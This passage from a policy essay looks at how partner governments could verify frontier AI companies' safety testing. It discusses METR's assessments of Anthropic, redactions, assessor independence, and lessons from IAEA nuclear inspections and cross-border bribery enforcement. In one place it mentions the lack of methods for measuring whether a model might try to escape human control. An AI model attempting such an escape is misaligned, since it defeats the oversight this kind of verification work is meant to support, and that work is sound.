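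Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge but plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which asked for independent outside auditors or evaluators. The shortfall is public, so it isn't firm-level defection, but it shows how much a company can narrow an assessor's access and still meet a loosely worded commitment.

### What the assessors have found

METR published its first high-access findings on Anthropic on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

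The private evidence also changed how METR read one of Anthropic's public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but a partner government that read only the public report would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

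METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic had removed nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though the older terms gave it a full veto. But those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while METR's later team saw extensive private data. A company will want to remove more when an assessor has seen more, so a heavily redacted report may reflect better access than an unredacted one.

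These findings are encouraging evidence that an embedded assessor can disagree with its host in public, but weaker evidence that one would catch a company cheating. Anthropic invited METR in, and the published work mostly concerns how risky the models are, not whether staff ran every test the company had promised. There is little to judge yet in OpenAI's new programme, since Transluce's access starts only in December and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

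Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends or other strong connections at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR contradicted Anthropic in November, after Gyges wrote, which counts against the charge that it is too close to criticise but doesn't address the point about revocation. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, much like Tirole's supervisor, who gains from staying on good terms with the agent. Goodfire is also in an awkward position, since Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down.

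Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a different objection, that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to apply. This is a strong objection to asking an assessor whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to asking whether a company ran a particular test on a particular version for the promised ten days. Governments could begin with factual questions like this, which also require the company to reveal fewer secrets than a risk estimate does.

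### How nuclear inspectors assess a whole country

Partner governments could send their own inspectors, as they do for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use this material only for permitted purposes. Member states fund the agency, its inspectors come from many countries, and a state can object to individual inspectors. The agency reports serious problems to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council.

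The IAEA assesses each state as a whole as well as its individual facilities. About once a year, analysts compare what the state declares, what inspectors find, and what other sources show, including news, scientific papers and information from other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). For example, a plant's records might match an inspector's measurements, while another country's trade figures show a shipment that appears in neither.

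An AI agreement could work the same way. The home government would declare which models its companies had tested and how many inspections it had carried out. Inspectors would interview testers and read a sample of the test logs, and analysts would compare the declaration and the inspectors' findings with staff complaints, incident reports and published research. If a home government reported 20 thorough inspections and none of the testers remembered one, the partners would have reason to doubt the government as well as its companies.

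Krawec considers 24 of the IAEA's tools and finds that some would be much easier to copy than others. Researchers could build a public database of AI developments quickly, because they would not need any government's or company's permission. The IAEA's own database collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day sorting them. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre would be harder to introduce, because no international body has the power to demand them.

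Inspectors also need a way to respond when a company refuses them access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. A company would then gain less by blocking inspectors. It might still have an honest reason to refuse, such as protecting a trade secret, and an independent panel could hear that objection within a few days.

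### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In 2004 the IAEA had to decide how to treat a friendly, cooperative government that had broken its obligations and blamed its scientists. That February, South Korea brought into force an additional protocol, which required it to declare more of its nuclear research and give inspectors wider access. In August the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it, and said they had acted without its knowledge or authorisation. It also acknowledged that researchers had separated a little plutonium in 1982.

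That November, the director general reported to the IAEA board that the enriched uranium amounted to about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%, and the plutonium to about 0.7 grams. Both quantities were less than a ten-thousandth of what the agency considers enough for a bomb. The board expressed serious concern that South Korea had not reported the work, but it did not formally find the country non-compliant or refer the case to the Security Council. By 2008 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use.

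South Korea's explanation was plausible but hard to verify. The amounts were tiny, and a government hiding a weapons programme would have had little reason to volunteer the laser work. But the scientists worked for a state institute, and the two experiments were 18 years apart, which makes it harder to blame a few curious individuals. In the late 1990s, inspectors had also found traces of plutonium at the site of the older experiment, so the government may have expected questions about it.

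The new duty to declare research seems to have mattered a great deal, because it forced someone in government to ask the laboratories what they had done. An AI agreement could require each home government to declare every safety test that its companies had planned but not finished. An inattentive regulator would then have to find out, and a company that had kept quiet would have to either disclose the unfinished tests or lie about them.

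The board responded mildly, and North Korea complained at the time of a double standard. Leniency encourages a government to disclose breaches by its companies or scientists, which is valuable when inspectors would struggle to find them alone. But it could also let a government tolerate a breach for years and then escape punishment by disclosing it. Partners could reduce this risk by being lenient only if a government reports a breach promptly after learning of it, and by checking when it learned.

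### Remedies for a lax home government

If a home government won't police its companies, a joint inspection team can bring in people with less reason to protect those companies. Argentina and Brazil have had a joint nuclear agency since 1991 that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A country that leaks information about the other's facilities or harasses their staff can expect the same in return, which discourages both. An AI agreement would lack this balance if one country had nearly all the frontier companies, because that country would be inspected often but have few foreign companies to inspect.

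Inspectors can sometimes do their job without seeing the most valuable secrets. In 2004 Brazil blocked IAEA inspectors' view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect what it regarded as a commercial design. After months of negotiation, Brazil and the agency agreed on a way to check the uranium without fully exposing the machines. A joint AI inspection team could similarly see the dates, versions and results of tests without seeing how the company had trained the model. Some results reveal what an unreleased model can do, so partners might choose inspectors with no ties to their own AI companies and bar them from joining one for several years afterward.

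An embedded assessor or company could also report directly, sending every partner government the same report it sends at home, so that one inattentive official could not cause a breach to be missed. The home government would give up less authority than it would with partner inspections, since no foreign inspector would have to enter a building. But sharing full reports could expose commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted information from METR's report that might help its competitors, and some partner governments would like their own companies to compete with Anthropic. Partners could instead receive short factual answers, while a small team they had all approved reviewed the full evidence. The home government might object even to this, because its allies would know about a breach before it had decided what to do.

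The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a way to make access to computing depend on reporting. Developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud providers would check the notification before supplying the chips. Only certified developers from participating countries would get large amounts of computing. But a company that owns its data centres could avoid this check, and the board warns that others could rent computing in countries outside the system.

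Partner governments can also make access to their markets conditional on inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for airlines by rating foreign regulators. After it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the authority passed a new assessment in September 2023. Rating the regulator works well when a government tolerates cheating by its own companies, because partners don't need to prove that any one company cheated.

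But such a rating punishes careful companies along with careless ones, and it could serve as a disguised trade barrier. A partner with a struggling AI company would gain if a foreign rival failed an inspection. Published criteria, and assessors from countries with no competing company, would make this kind of abuse harder. Exclusion would also hurt the partner's own businesses, which might lose access to the best models, so small partners would have to act together to make the threat credible. Exclusion would do nothing about a model that the company used only internally.

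If companies were liable in several countries, a partner government could prosecute a company that its home government had spared. Bribery law already allows this in many cases, and in Crippa and colleagues' data, authorities outside the company's home country were the first to uncover nearly half of the known cases. Foreign prosecutions can also prompt a government to do more itself. France strengthened its anti-corruption law in 2016, after American authorities fined several large French companies. In 2020, Airbus paid about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States to settle bribery investigations, and France received the largest share.

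One of those earlier cases shows how a foreign prosecution can look like help for a rival. The French engineering company Alstom agreed in 2014 to sell most of its energy business to the American company General Electric while the US Justice Department was investigating Alstom for bribery. Alstom pleaded guilty that December and agreed to pay $772 million. Some French politicians suspected that the investigation had pushed Alstom into the sale. Nobody has shown that prosecutors acted for General Electric, but the suspicion damaged trust between allies.

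Prosecuting an AI company abroad would be harder than prosecuting a briber, because most of the evidence would be in the home country, where a law could forbid giving it to foreign authorities. Companies could also be fined several times for one breach. Partners could agree to count fines already paid toward their own, and to give the home government six months to open a serious case before they opened theirs. This would respect the home government's authority without letting it block a case by doing nothing.
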